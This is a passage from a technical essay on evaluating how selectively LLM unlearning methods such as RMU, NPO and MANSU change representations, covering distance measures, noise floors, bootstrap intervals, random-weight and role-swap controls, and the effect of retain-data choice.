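where $a_{(i)}$ and $a'_{(i)}$ are the $i$-th smallest projections. It detects changes in position and shape without estimating a covariance matrix. Its weakness is that most random directions are nearly perpendicular to any particular shift. If every point moves by a vector $v$, the result is $\lVert v\rVert/\sqrt{p}$, so a layer with 4,096 dimensions divides the shift by 64. That factor cancels in the ratio, but the error from sampling directions does not. With 50 random directions the squared distance has a standard error of about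 20%, and with 1,000 about 4.5%.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the pattern of relationships among the texts. Stack the vectors from each model as the rows of matrices $H$ and $H'$, and subtract each column's mean. The linear version is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert H'^{\top}H \rVert_F^2}{\lVert H^{\top}H \rVert_F\,\lVert H'^{\top}H' \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is a similarity, so the corresponding distance is $1-\text{CKA}$. It detects a change in which texts lie near which. It is exactly zero if an edit adds the same vector to every text, rotates the whole cloud or enlarges it uniformly. This is a serious drawback for judging RMU, which pushes all forget tokens towards one target, because CKA removes whatever part of the movement the texts have in common.

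*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) uses cosine similarity instead of CKA to measure how each question's representation changed, because CKA gives only one score for the whole set of questions.

For example, two texts might have one-dimensional representations at −1 and +1. The table compares the distances, unsquared, after three possible edits, with $\gamma = 2$ for MMD.

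| Edit | Mean displacement | Fréchet | MMD | Sliced Wasserstein | $1-\text{CKA}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to both | 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 1 | 0 |
| Swap them | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Double both | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 1 | 0 |

Swapping the points moves each text by 2, the largest displacement in the table. The three cloud distances are still zero because the cloud still has one point at −1 and one at +1. A cloud distance could also be zero if unlearning made a language model represent each forgotten author as it used to represent another.

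For the swap, $1-\text{CKA}$ is zero only because swapping two points is the same as reflecting them. If three texts at −1, 0 and +1 move to 0, +1 and −1 respectively, the cloud distances are still zero, but $1-\text{CKA}$ is 0.75 because the texts have different neighbours.

Mean displacement is the natural default when both models run on the same texts. A cloud distance such as MMD is a useful second measurement. If displacement is large and MMD is near zero, the points for individual texts have moved but the cloud as a whole has barely changed.

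### Squares, ceilings and noise floors

Software often returns MMD and the Fréchet distance in squared form. Shifts of 0.60 and 0.05 have a ratio of 12, while their squares, 0.36 and 0.0025, have a ratio of 144. Both ratios are valid, but a threshold chosen for one doesn't apply to the other. In Kaleem's experiments, for example, ordinary NPO had drift ratios of up to 1.24, which is below the required 1.5, but squaring 1.24 gives 1.54, which would pass.

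MMD² also has an upper limit of 2 when the kernel's values lie between 0 and 1, because its first two terms add up to at most 2 and the last can only reduce the total. If each cloud is so tight that it is practically a single point, then for a shift of $\delta$ and a bandwidth of 1, MMD² is $2(1-e^{-\delta^2})$.

| Forget shift | Retain shift | Ratio of shifts | MMD, forget | MMD, retain | Ratio of MMDs |
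|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 | 0.778 | 0.071 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 60 | 1.414 | 0.071 | 20.0 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 600 | 1.414 | 0.071 | 20.0 |
| 30 | 3 | 10 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 1.0 |

For small shifts, the MMD ratio is close to the ratio of the shifts themselves. Once the forget value reaches its maximum, moving the forget texts further doesn't change it. In the last row, the retain value has also reached its maximum, so an edit that moved the forget texts ten times as far as the retain texts looks completely unselective. With a wider bandwidth, MMD reaches its maximum at larger shifts but is less sensitive to fine detail. RMU can produce very large activations, so an evaluator using MMD on it should check how close the forget value is to its maximum.

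A noise floor, by contrast, raises small shifts. If an evaluator runs 100 virology papers through the original model and 100 different ones through the unlearned model, the clouds will differ by chance even if the models are identical. The simplest estimate of MMD² averages over all pairs of points, including each point with itself. With identical models, its expected value is $2(1-\bar{k})/n$, where $n$ is the number of papers per model and $\bar{k}$ is the average kernel value for two different papers. If $\bar{k}$ is 0.5, the noise floor in this example is 0.01.

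Adding 0.01 to the squared forget shift of 0.36 and the squared retain shift of 0.0025 gives 0.37 and 0.0125, so the ratio falls from 144 to 29.6. The squared forget shift hardly changes, but the squared retain shift becomes five times as large. Even an edit with the same forget shift and no retain shift would have a ratio of only 37.

Unequal samples can push the ratio up instead. Xiang and colleagues used TOFU's smallest forget split, which has 40 questions about two authors. The other 198 authors have 3,960 questions. If an evaluator kept these sample sizes but used different questions for the two models, the floors would be 0.025 and about 0.00025 (again with $\bar{k} = 0.5$). An unlearning method that did nothing would then have a squared ratio of about 99.

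### When there are too few texts

Small samples distort the Fréchet distance most because it requires a full covariance matrix. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Forty texts span at most 39 directions around their mean, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 4,057 others, whatever the true variance is.

Two separate sets of 40 texts will span almost entirely different directions. Their covariance matrices barely overlap, so the term $2(\Sigma\Sigma')^{1/2}$ is close to zero and the formula gives roughly the sum of both clouds' variances. For two samples from the same perfectly round cloud, the covariance part of the distance alone is about nine tenths of that sum, although the true distance is zero. The error is smaller for real activations because they vary mostly along a limited number of directions. Running the same texts through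 both models reduces it much more, because the two estimates then share most of their errors. An evaluator can also project the vectors onto a few dozen directions first, but this may discard the directions that unlearning changed.

CKA errs in the other direction, making unrelated clouds look similar. When there are far more dimensions than texts, random vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so every random cloud has much the same pattern of relationships between texts. For two unrelated round clouds with $p$ dimensions and $n$ texts, the expected CKA is roughly $p/(p+n)$. With 4,096 dimensions and 100 texts that is 0.98, so $1-\text{CKA}$ would be only about 0.02, as if almost nothing had changed.

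With any distance, when the retain shift is small, a small error in it can change the ratio a lot. Suppose the forget shift is 0.60 and the retain shift is 0.05, and the retain shift has a standard error of 0.02. Within two standard errors, the retain shift could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.09, which puts the ratio between 60 and 6.7. With a standard error of 0.002, the ratio would be between about 13 and 11. If the range for the retain shift includes zero, the ratio has no upper limit that the data can establish. This problem gets worse as the edit preserves the retain set better.

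Some researchers add a small constant to the denominator, as *Neuralyzing the Trace* does in its selectivity score for features. This prevents division by zero, but when the denominator is tiny, the constant determines the ratio. A forget shift of 0.60 with no retain shift scores 60 if the constant is 0.01 and 600 if it is 0.001.

### Correcting for noise and reporting uncertainty

The best protection against a noise floor is to run exactly the same texts through both models. If the models are identical, so are the vectors, and the mean displacement is exactly zero. MMD needs some care here, however. The usual unbiased estimate, which Bounliphone and colleagues and Ribero and colleagues both give, leaves out each point's similarity to itself:

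$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(h_i,h_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(h'_i,h'_j) - \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(h_i,h'_j).$$

This is correct on average for two independent samples. For the same texts in both models, the last sum still includes each text's similarity to its own counterpart, which pulls the estimate down. Two identical models would score −0.01 in the example with 100 texts. A second version given by Bounliphone and colleagues leaves out those pairs as well:

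$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\left[k(h_i,h_j)+k(h'_i,h'_j)-k(h_i,h'_j)-k(h_j,h'_i)\right].$$

With identical models, every term is zero. This is the version to use when both models run on the same texts.

When the texts have to differ, for example because each model produces its own answers, the evaluator can use a split-sample noise floor. The evaluator randomly divides texts from one set into two groups, runs both through the original model and measures the distance between them. The floor is the average distance over many random divisions. The groups should be the same size as the samples in the real comparison, because the floor depends on $n$, and the forget and retain sets each need their own floor. Ribero and colleagues use a related, more formal method, the permutation test, which pools the two samples, reshuffles the labels many times and checks how often the reshuffled distance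 is at least as large as the real one.

Subtracting the floor corrects the average but does not make the ratio stable. In the earlier example, subtracting 0.01 from 0.37 and 0.0125 restores the ratio of 144. But if the true floor could be anywhere from 0.008 to 0.012, the corrected ratio could range from 80 to 716. An unbiased estimate of a retain shift near zero can also be negative, which makes the ratio meaningless. A lower bound is then more informative. If the retain shift is probably no more than 0.09 and the forget shift is 0.60, the ratio is probably at least 6.7.

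A bootstrap interval shows how much the ratio depends on the particular texts. The evaluator draws a new forget sample of the original size from the existing one, with replacement, and does the same for the retain sample. The evaluator then computes the ratio, repeats the process a few thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For MMD, copies of the same text should not count as different texts, because their perfect similarity would distort the estimate. The evaluator should also resample units that vary independently. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, so resampling single questions would make the interval too narrow. Resampling authors is better, but with only two forgotten authors, a bootstrap gives little information about the ratio for a third.

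The interval also doesn't include variation between training runs, which an evaluator can measure only by repeating the unlearning. Xiang and colleagues repeated their main output tests with five random choices of forgotten authors, and *Neuralyzing the Trace* repeats its whole procedure, including the initial fine-tuning, with five random seeds.

### The relative MMD test

Another way to avoid an unstable ratio is to test a difference. Bounliphone and colleagues designed their test to decide which of two generative models produces samples closer to real data. It takes a reference sample $X$ and two candidates, $Y$ and $Z$. The null hypothesis is that $X$ is at least as close to $Y$ as to $Z$. The p-value is

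$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2(X,Y)-\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2(X,Z)}{\sqrt{\sigma_{XY}^2+\sigma_{XZ}^2-2\sigma_{XYXZ}}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the first two terms under the root are the variances of the two estimates, and $\sigma_{XYXZ}$ is their covariance. The covariance matters because both estimates use $X$, so an unusual reference sample affects both. In simulations, this test detected real differences more often than a simpler one that split $X$ in half to keep the estimates independent.

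Ribero and colleagues applied the test to unlearning because an ordinary comparison of two samples had proved too strict. They trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and made them forget ten randomly chosen images. Each data point in their samples was a separately trained network, and they used 5,000 networks for each method. A standard MMD test distinguished every unlearning method from the retrained networks every time. But it also rejected networks that had been retrained without the ten images, only because they had trained for half as long or with a different batch size.

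The three-sample version tests whether the unlearned networks are closer to the retrained ones or to the originals. It never rejected the two retrained variants, and it always rejected fine-tuning, pruning and a method called selective synaptic dampening. Random-label training was the only approximate method that passed. Passing means only that the test found no evidence that the unlearned networks were closer to the originals. Ribero and colleagues used simplified implementations and warn against ranking the methods on these results.

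The test compares distances between models, but the same reasoning applies to forget and retain shifts. To check whether $S$ is greater than some value $c$, an evaluator can test whether $D_f^2 - c^2D_r^2$ is greater than zero, which avoids dividing by the retain shift. If the forget and retain texts are independent samples, the covariance is zero and the variance of the estimated difference is $\sigma_f^2 + c^4\sigma_r^2$, where $\sigma_f^2$ and $\sigma_r^2$ are the variances of the two squared estimates.

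The normal approximation assumes that the clouds in each comparison differ. If the retain set has not moved at all, its estimate of MMD² is not normally distributed. This has little effect on the p-value if the forget set has clearly moved, because the retain estimate then adds hardly any noise to the difference. If neither set has moved, the p-value is unreliable.

### Shared movement and large background directions

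Xiang and colleagues' results show how two reasonable distances can describe the same edit differently. They translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish and trained models to answer questions about the forgotten authors with some version of "I don't know". They then scaled the forget questions' representations to length 1 and compared those from before and after unlearning, using the mean displacement and the centroid distance, $\lVert\mu'-\mu\rVert$, which compares only the centres of the two sets of vectors.

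In Qwen2.5-7B the mean displacement was small in the early and middle layers and grew sharply near the output. The centroid distance stayed roughly constant through the network for most languages, although for Chinese it rose steeply between about layers 8 and 18. Xiang and colleagues explain the difference by splitting each question's movement into two parts:

$$h'_i - h_i = g + \varepsilon_i,$$

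where $g$ is the average movement of all the questions and $\varepsilon_i$ is what is particular to question $i$. The common shift $g$ has about the same size at every layer, while the individual movements grow towards the output.

The average squared displacement equals $\lVert g\rVert^2$ plus the average of $\lVert\varepsilon_i\rVert^2$. In an invented example, the common shift is 0.3 for both forget and retain texts at every layer. The individual movements have a typical size of 0.1, except that those of the forget texts grow to 0.8 near the output. The centroid ratio is then 1 at every layer, while the ratio of root-mean-square displacements rises from 1 in the early layers to 2.7 near the output. CKA would leave out the common shift. Reporting the common and individual parts separately shows which one is responsible for a high ratio.

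With 40 questions, some of the apparent common shift may be due to chance. Independent movements of size 0.8 would not cancel perfectly, so their average would typically have a length of about 0.13.

Distances also give more weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot. *Neuralyzing the Trace* measures how much the variance can differ between directions, using the fourth layer from the output of a small Qwen model. The three most variable directions in the background activations, which came from TOFU's retain questions and Wikipedia text, have a total variance of 3,787,695. After those directions are removed from the forget activations, the three most variable directions that remain have a total variance of 11,517, which is 329 times smaller. The remainder contains other material besides the forgotten knowledge, so this is not a clean measurement of that knowledge, but the gap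 is far larger than a random split of the same data produces.

The paper uses the gap to explain why autoencoders, which learn to reproduce activations, tend to pick up background structure before anything specific to one author. The same arithmetic applies to an unscaled distance. Measured by length, the background is typically about 1,946 and the target-specific part about 107. Suppose an edit erases the whole target-specific part and also stretches the background by 5% for every text. The retain texts move by about 97 and the forget texts by about 145, so the ratio is only 1.49 even though the erasure was complete.

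MMD can miss such a change altogether. If the bandwidth is the typical distance between two background points, erasing only the target-specific part gives an MMD² of at most 0.003, well below the noise floor of 0.01 in the earlier example.

Cosine similarity does not solve the problem. Xiang and colleagues found that even unrelated questions had highly similar vectors, so they looked at how the similarity changed across layers and models and gave little weight to its absolute value.

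Rescaling helps more: dividing each of the six directions in the Qwen example by its own standard deviation raises the ratio from 1.49 to about 20. *Neuralyzing the Trace* standardises each coordinate of the activations before training its autoencoder. This is simpler but only partly equalises the directions, because a high-variance direction usually runs across many coordinates. Rescaling also magnifies noise in directions that hardly vary, and it requires variance estimates, which are poor in small samples. The evaluator should therefore estimate the scale from a large body of general text in the original model and apply it to both the forget and the retain sets.

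## When is a high ratio evidence of a targeted change?

An evaluator who reports a high selectivity ratio usually wants to conclude that unlearning acted on the target domain and did not degrade the model generally. General damage depends on the size of the retain shift, which can't be read from the ratio. The evidence for targeting depends on what ratio an untargeted change would have produced, because some texts' representations move further than others under almost any change to the weights. If the forget texts are among them, even random damage will produce a ratio above 1.

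It helps to treat the ratio as a product,

$$S = b \times t,$$

where the baseline $b$ is the ratio that an untargeted change would produce and $t$ is the targeting factor. Suppose a method shifts the forget set by 0.60 and the retain set by 0.05, while a random change to the same weights shifts them by 0.15 and 0.05. The baseline is 3, so the method's ratio of 12 is only four times the control. That is still evidence of targeting, but much weaker evidence than 12 suggests. If the random change also had a ratio of 12, the method's ratio would be no evidence of targeting at all.

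### Why forget texts may move further anyway

The simplest reason is activation size. A linear layer multiplies its input vector $a$ by a matrix of weights. If a random change $E$ to that matrix has independent entries with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the output moves by $Ea$, and

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert Ea\rVert_2^2 = p\,\sigma^2\lVert a\rVert_2^2,$$

where $p$ is the number of outputs. A text whose activations are three times as large therefore moves three times as far, which is enough to produce the baseline of 3 in the example. Dividing each shift by the size of the original representation, as Kaleem's drift ratio does, removes much of this effect, although later layers may still amplify changes more for some texts than for others.

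The ratio depends on text length if the evaluator averages over tokens. Suppose an edit moves every token equally far but in unrelated directions. The average over $T$ tokens then moves only about $1/\sqrt{T}$ as far as a single token. With forget questions of 20 tokens and retain articles of 500, the ratio would be about 5, even though the edit moved every token equally far.

The original model may also have memorised the forget texts more thoroughly. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) argues that memorisation leaves a model in a less stable state, which unlearning disturbs more easily. Noise in the training inputs makes a model memorise more, so the paper trained models with different amounts of noise and then unlearned a tenth of the training set. The loss on the forget set rose faster in the models with noisier inputs. This experiment compared different models, not two sets of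 text in one model, and it measured loss instead of representations. Still, it is a reason to compare TOFU's forgotten authors with its other fictional authors, whom the model learned in the same way, and not only with general text.

An evaluator can check for some of these differences before unlearning. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) defines the noise sensitivity of a model's layers as how strongly they react to random noise on the forget set, and suggests it as a possible measure of how hard unlearning will be. Measuring it on the retain set too would show whether the forget texts are unusually sensitive. The evaluator should use the original model because, according to the paper, unlearning should make a model less sensitive to noise on the forget set. This is a quick first check, but it can't replace a control intervention because it tests noise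 in the activations rather than a change in the weights.

Format and rare tokens can mislead in another way. If the forget set consists of research papers and the retain set of encyclopedia articles, an edit might disturb how the model handles citations, gene names or section headings. The ratio would then be high because the edit targeted a style of writing rather than hazardous virology. Comparing the edit with a random weight change cannot reveal this problem, because a random change shows only how sensitive each set of texts is to weight changes in general.

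### Control interventions

For the random control, the evaluator copies the original model and adds random noise to the weights that the unlearning method changed. The noise should have the same norm as the method's change in each weight matrix, not just in total. RMU, for example, updates only a few layers, so noise spread over the whole network would be a different kind of intervention. Alternatively, the evaluator can shuffle the entries of the method's update within each matrix, which preserves the mix of large and small changes.

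Noise of equal norm may barely change the representations, because training moves the weights in directions to which the network responds strongly, and random noise has only a small component in those directions. The evaluator can then add a second noise control, scaled up until its retain shift matches the method's, as in the example where both shifts are 0.05. Several random draws are better than one because the control's ratio varies from draw to draw.

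For tests of changes to training data, *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (2026) recommends reporting the size of a perturbation both as calculated and as applied, because steps such as clipping can alter it. It also recommends matching controls on training steps, gradient evaluations and total running time, and choosing each control to suit the claim. A random weight change can test whether a method is more targeted than noise, but not whether it is more targeted than any other training on the same texts.

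To test whether a high ratio is evidence of a targeted change, the evaluator compares it with the ratio from ordinary fine-tuning. This control trains the original model to predict the forget texts better, with the same number of steps and the same learning rate as unlearning. Fine-tuning is quite likely to give a high ratio too, because training on one kind of input often changes the model's behavior on that kind of input most. If fine-tuning gives a ratio of 10, a ratio of 12 for unlearning shows little more than that the model was trained on the forget texts.

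Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, found this pattern without any unlearning. They fine-tuned BERT, an early 12-layer language model, on tasks including judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and answering questions about a passage (SQuAD). They then compared the original and fine-tuned models using a method that, like CKA, is based on how similar the representations of different inputs are to one another. Fine-tuning greatly changed the representations of inputs from the task but had little effect on those of other sentences. But probes for eight linguistic tasks usually lost only 0.5 to 2% of their performance, so the large changes had not erased most of the model's linguistic information.

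Some of the difference in shift in this example may also come from layout. SQuAD's inputs join a question to a Wikipedia passage, and Merchant and colleagues used ordinary Wikipedia sentences as inputs from outside the task, so the two kinds of input differ more in layout than in subject.

A matched corpus can control for differences in format. Hazardous virology papers, for example, could be matched with plant ecology papers of similar length, with similar numbers of citations and technical terms. Kaleem's drift ratio already uses prompts of matching form, and RMU's ratio was still well above 1, so format alone cannot explain that result.

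If matching whole corpora is impractical, the evaluator can compare texts within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a similar approach to control for position. It trained probes to predict which internal states from a chain of reasoning would lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average AUC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For unlearning, the evaluator could sort texts into bands by length and calculate the ratio within each band. If the overall ratio is 12 but the ratio within every band is about 3, differences in length account for much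 of the overall ratio.

### Swapping the roles

In a role swap, the evaluator uses the same method to unlearn the neighbouring domain from a second copy of the original model, with virology on the retain side. The evaluator measures the same two samples in the same way, keeping virology in the numerator. The ratio should fall below 1 if the method is targeted, but stay high if virology texts are simply more sensitive.

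| Explanation | Ratio after unlearning virology | Ratio after unlearning general biology |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity only ($b = 12$, $t = 1$) | 12 | 12 |
| Targeting only ($b = 1$, $t = 12$) | 12 | 0.083 |
| Both ($b = 3$, $t = 4$) | 12 | 0.75 |

If the method targets both domains equally well, the first ratio is $S_1 = bt$ and the second is $S_2 = b/t$. Then

$$t = \sqrt{S_1/S_2}, \qquad b = \sqrt{S_1 S_2}.$$

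In the last row these give 4 and 3, the same values as the random control in the earlier example. If the two controls disagreed, at least one of their assumptions would be wrong. Equal targeting is the doubtful assumption here, because virology depends on general biology and the overlap may make one direction harder than the other. The swap also doesn't rule out format as the target, since a method that removes a style of writing would probably show the same reversal. The swap works best on corpora already matched for format.

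### Control tasks for probes

Researchers who train probes ran into much the same difficulty earlier. A probe can score well because a representation contains the information, or because the probe itself is powerful enough to learn the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, separated these by giving each probe a second task that it could only memorise. They worked with ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, and with part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. In the control task, every distinct word gets one random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. Selectivity is then

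$$\text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26.0. The probes did about equally well on the real task, but the first probe's high control score shows that it can memorise almost any labelling. Reducing the first probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its real-task accuracy by only 0.1 points.

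The control also reversed the ranking of two ELMo layers. With the linear probe, the first layer had slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 points against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps the probe without any knowledge of grammar. Similarly, a method with a ratio of 12 could be less targeted than one with a ratio of 8 if its control scored 6 and the other's scored 2.

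Their selectivity is a difference between two tasks on one model, not a ratio of shifts between two models. Research on the inner workings of language models still uses the word this way, for instance in the overview *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). The habit of measuring how far a result exceeds a control carries over to unlearning.

A poor control can also mislead. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this design, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always gets the same tag in the control task. The control may be too easy and unlike real language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on the random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe tested by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although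 another of the paper's experiments had suggested that it was the most selective. Using a random weight change as the control for unlearning carries a similar risk, because trained changes differ from noise in many ways besides their target.

### Pruning away the ability to code

*Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024), an early study of unlearning in language models, included both a random control and a role swap. Pochinkov and Schoots deleted neurons to remove a model's ability to predict computer code. The forget data was code from GitHub, and the retain data was the Pile, a large collection of general text from which they had filtered out most of the code. They scored each neuron by dividing its average absolute activation on the forget data by its average on the retain data. They deleted the 2% of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the scores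 and repeated this 50 times, until no feed-forward neurons were left.

Pruning OPT-6.7B, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to remove coding ability reduced accuracy on code by about 35% and accuracy on the Pile by 5%. When accuracy on code fell by 80%, accuracy on the Pile fell by about 20%. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, rose 64-fold on code when it doubled on the Pile. Pruning the model to keep coding ability instead reduced accuracy on the Pile more than accuracy on code, so a difference in sensitivity alone can't explain the results.

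However, random pruning also affected code and general text differently. The largest gap in accuracy loss that Pochinkov and Schoots recorded at any stage of random pruning depended on whether the target was code or the Pile. After the swap, some ways of choosing attention neurons also did worse than random pruning, so a method that looks selective in one direction needs a separate control in the other.

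Pochinkov and Schoots ask whether pruning removed knowledge of programming or just the ability to handle text that looks like code, but their study does not settle the question. They repeated the evaluation without the 50 most common tokens, which in Python include line breaks, brackets and the word "import", and counted a prediction as correct if the right token was among the model's top ten. Selectivity increased slightly, so these tokens do not account for the whole effect. Python was also harder to separate from code in general than code was from the Pile. Python both looks much like other programming languages and shares concepts with them, so this result fits both explanations.

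All of these measurements are of outputs. They support the claim that some neurons matter more for code than for other text, but they don't show how much the representations of code or other text changed.

### Changes in a circuit and changes on a domain

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, measure changes in activations, but they compare two parts of a model instead of two sets of text. They look for a circuit, meaning the components most responsible for the model's answers to the forget questions. To find it, they compare the model's output on each question with a right answer attached and with a wrong one, and estimate how much each connection contributes to the difference. They add up these contributions over 50 forget examples and select the feed-forward sublayers with the highest totals. The paper is inconsistent about the circuit's size, giving it as ten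 sublayers in one passage and five in others.

Their unlearning method, MANSU, updates only this circuit. For a set of components $C$, they define the activation shift as

$$\text{AS}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C}\frac{\lVert \text{act}_i(D_f;\theta') - \text{act}_i(D_f;\theta)\rVert_2}{\lVert \text{act}_i(D_f;\theta)\rVert_2},$$

where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the original and unlearned models, and $D_f$ is again the forget set. Dividing the shift inside the circuit by the shift outside gives a concentration ratio. Both shifts use only forget data. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WMDP biology, with accuracies in per cent and the ratios calculated from their figures.

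| Method | Shift inside | Shift outside | Concentration ratio | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy (WMDP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | – | 76.3 | 76.3 | 60.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.523 | 0.311 | 1.68 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 23.5 |
| NPO | 0.849 | 0.509 | 1.67 | 44.3 | 50.3 | 56.3 |
| LUNAR | 1.187 | 0.312 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 61.9 | 57.1 |
| MANSU | 0.412 | 0.138 | 2.99 | 43.0 | 52.3 | 57.3 |

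MANSU's change is more concentrated in the circuit than that of gradient ascent or NPO, which is unsurprising because MANSU may edit only the circuit. LUNAR has the highest ratio, although it edits a single weight matrix outside the circuit to steer the model towards the state it is in when it cannot answer. The effects of this edit evidently reach the circuit through the later layers. LUNAR lowered accuracy by about 14 points on both the WMDP forget questions and the retain questions, so its change was highly concentrated in the circuit but did not selectively affect the forget questions.

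Besides computing this ratio, Sadhu and colleagues repeat the search for the circuit after unlearning and measure how much its contributions have changed, relative to their original size. The relative change was 1.143 for MANSU and 0.041 for LUNAR, so LUNAR changed the circuit's activations but hardly changed which connections produce the answer.

The MANSU controls test whether the choice of circuit matters. When MANSU was run on five randomly chosen sublayers, forget accuracy fell only to 50.0%, and the shift outside the circuit rose from 0.138 to 0.394. With the sublayers that contribute least, the figures were 55.1% and 0.481. These results support the choice of circuit, but they include just one random selection. Some of the rise would also be automatic if "outside" still means outside the original circuit, because the edited sublayers would then count as outside it. The control results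 don't include the shift inside the circuit, so MANSU's ratio of 2.99 has no random baseline.

Some of the activation figures are also questionable. For all five baselines other than LUNAR, the shift inside the circuit equals the change in contributions to three decimal places, on both models and all four datasets. Sadhu and colleagues say the two quantities track each other when a method edits the whole network, but different formulas would rarely agree this closely in all 40 cases. LUNAR's concentration ratio is also 3.8 in all eight combinations of model and dataset.

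A concentration ratio could not replace a selectivity ratio, even with perfect measurements. In this invented example, the evaluator measures both parts of the model on both sets of text.

| Edit | Inside, forget | Outside, forget | Inside, retain | Outside, retain | Concentration ratio | Selectivity ratio inside circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 1 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1 | 10 |

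Edit A changes a small part of the model for every input, as damage to a layer that all subjects use might. Edit B changes the whole model, but mostly when the model processes forget texts. A developer who wants to protect general biology needs something like B, no matter how well A is confined to its circuit.

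## How much does the ratio depend on the retain data?

The same model can have very different selectivity ratios with different retain sets. Suppose that unlearning shifts the representations of hazardous virology papers by 0.60, those of encyclopaedia articles by 0.05 and those of general biology papers by 0.30. With the same two models and the same forget shift, the ratio is 12 if the retain set is the encyclopaedia articles and 2 if it is the general biology papers.

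A mixed retain set can produce any value in between. If a fraction $q$ of the retain texts are biology papers and the rest are encyclopaedia articles, the mean displacement gives

$$S = \frac{0.60}{0.05 + 0.25q}.$$

| Share of biology papers | Retain shift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.050 | 12 |
| 10% | 0.075 | 8 |
| 20% | 0.100 | 6 |
| 50% | 0.175 | 3.4 |
| 100% | 0.300 | 2 |

Making one in ten of the retain texts a biology paper is enough to cut the ratio by a third. A ratio of 8 is therefore hard to interpret when a paper describes its retain data only as "general scientific text".

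The choice of retain data can also reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose a second method also shifts the virology papers by 0.60, but shifts the encyclopaedia articles by 0.10 and the biology papers by 0.12, giving ratios of 6 and 5. The first method looks twice as selective as the second when the evaluator uses the encyclopaedia articles, but less than half as selective when the evaluator uses the biology papers. A developer who wants the model to stay useful to biology students should prefer the second method.

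### Distant, neighbouring and overlapping data

Distant retain data shares almost no subject matter with the forget set. Data from a neighbouring domain is close in subject but doesn't contain the knowledge that the developer wants to remove, while overlapping data contains some of it. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that must forget a news article about an earthquake that Wikipedia also describes. The boundaries are not sharp, and a biology paper that explains how viruses enter cells might count as neighbouring for one developer and overlapping for another.

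The ratio also depends on whether the unlearning method trained on the retain data. RMU's loss penalises changes in the model's activations on its retain texts, so a small shift on those texts mostly shows that the training worked as intended. Unused texts from the same corpus are a better test, although they resemble the texts that RMU was trained to leave unchanged. A corpus not used in training is a harder test still.

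Many WMDP experiments use WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set for training. If an evaluator then measures the retain shift on encyclopaedia articles, the denominator could be small because the articles are far from the forget topic, or because similar text was in the retain set. In the example, the shift on the biology papers might have been larger because they are closer to virology, or because training did nothing to limit it.

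The evaluator can separate these explanations by adding a distant corpus excluded from training, such as posts from a cookery forum. If the posts shift by 0.06, closeness probably explains most of the biology papers' shift of 0.30. If they shift by 0.25, the lack of protection explains most of the 0.30.

### Training with closer retain data

WMDP comes with its own retain corpora, which are much closer to the forget sets than WikiText is. For biology, the forget and retain corpora both consist of research papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. The retain corpus leaves out the forget papers and is filtered by keyword to avoid the topics of the test questions. For cybersecurity, both consist of passages from GitHub, collected with different keywords.

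Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure the overlap in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*. They sampled 1,000 documents from each corpus and calculated the average share of a retain document's words that also occur in a forget document. The share was 20.8% for biology and 27.5% for cybersecurity. For pairs of consecutive words, it was 5.5% and 12.3%.

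These figures are hard to interpret by themselves. Any two English documents share words such as "the" and "of", and Dang and colleagues give scores only for the WMDP corpora, so there is no WikiText score to compare them with. The overlap also does not directly measure whether two documents contain the same facts.

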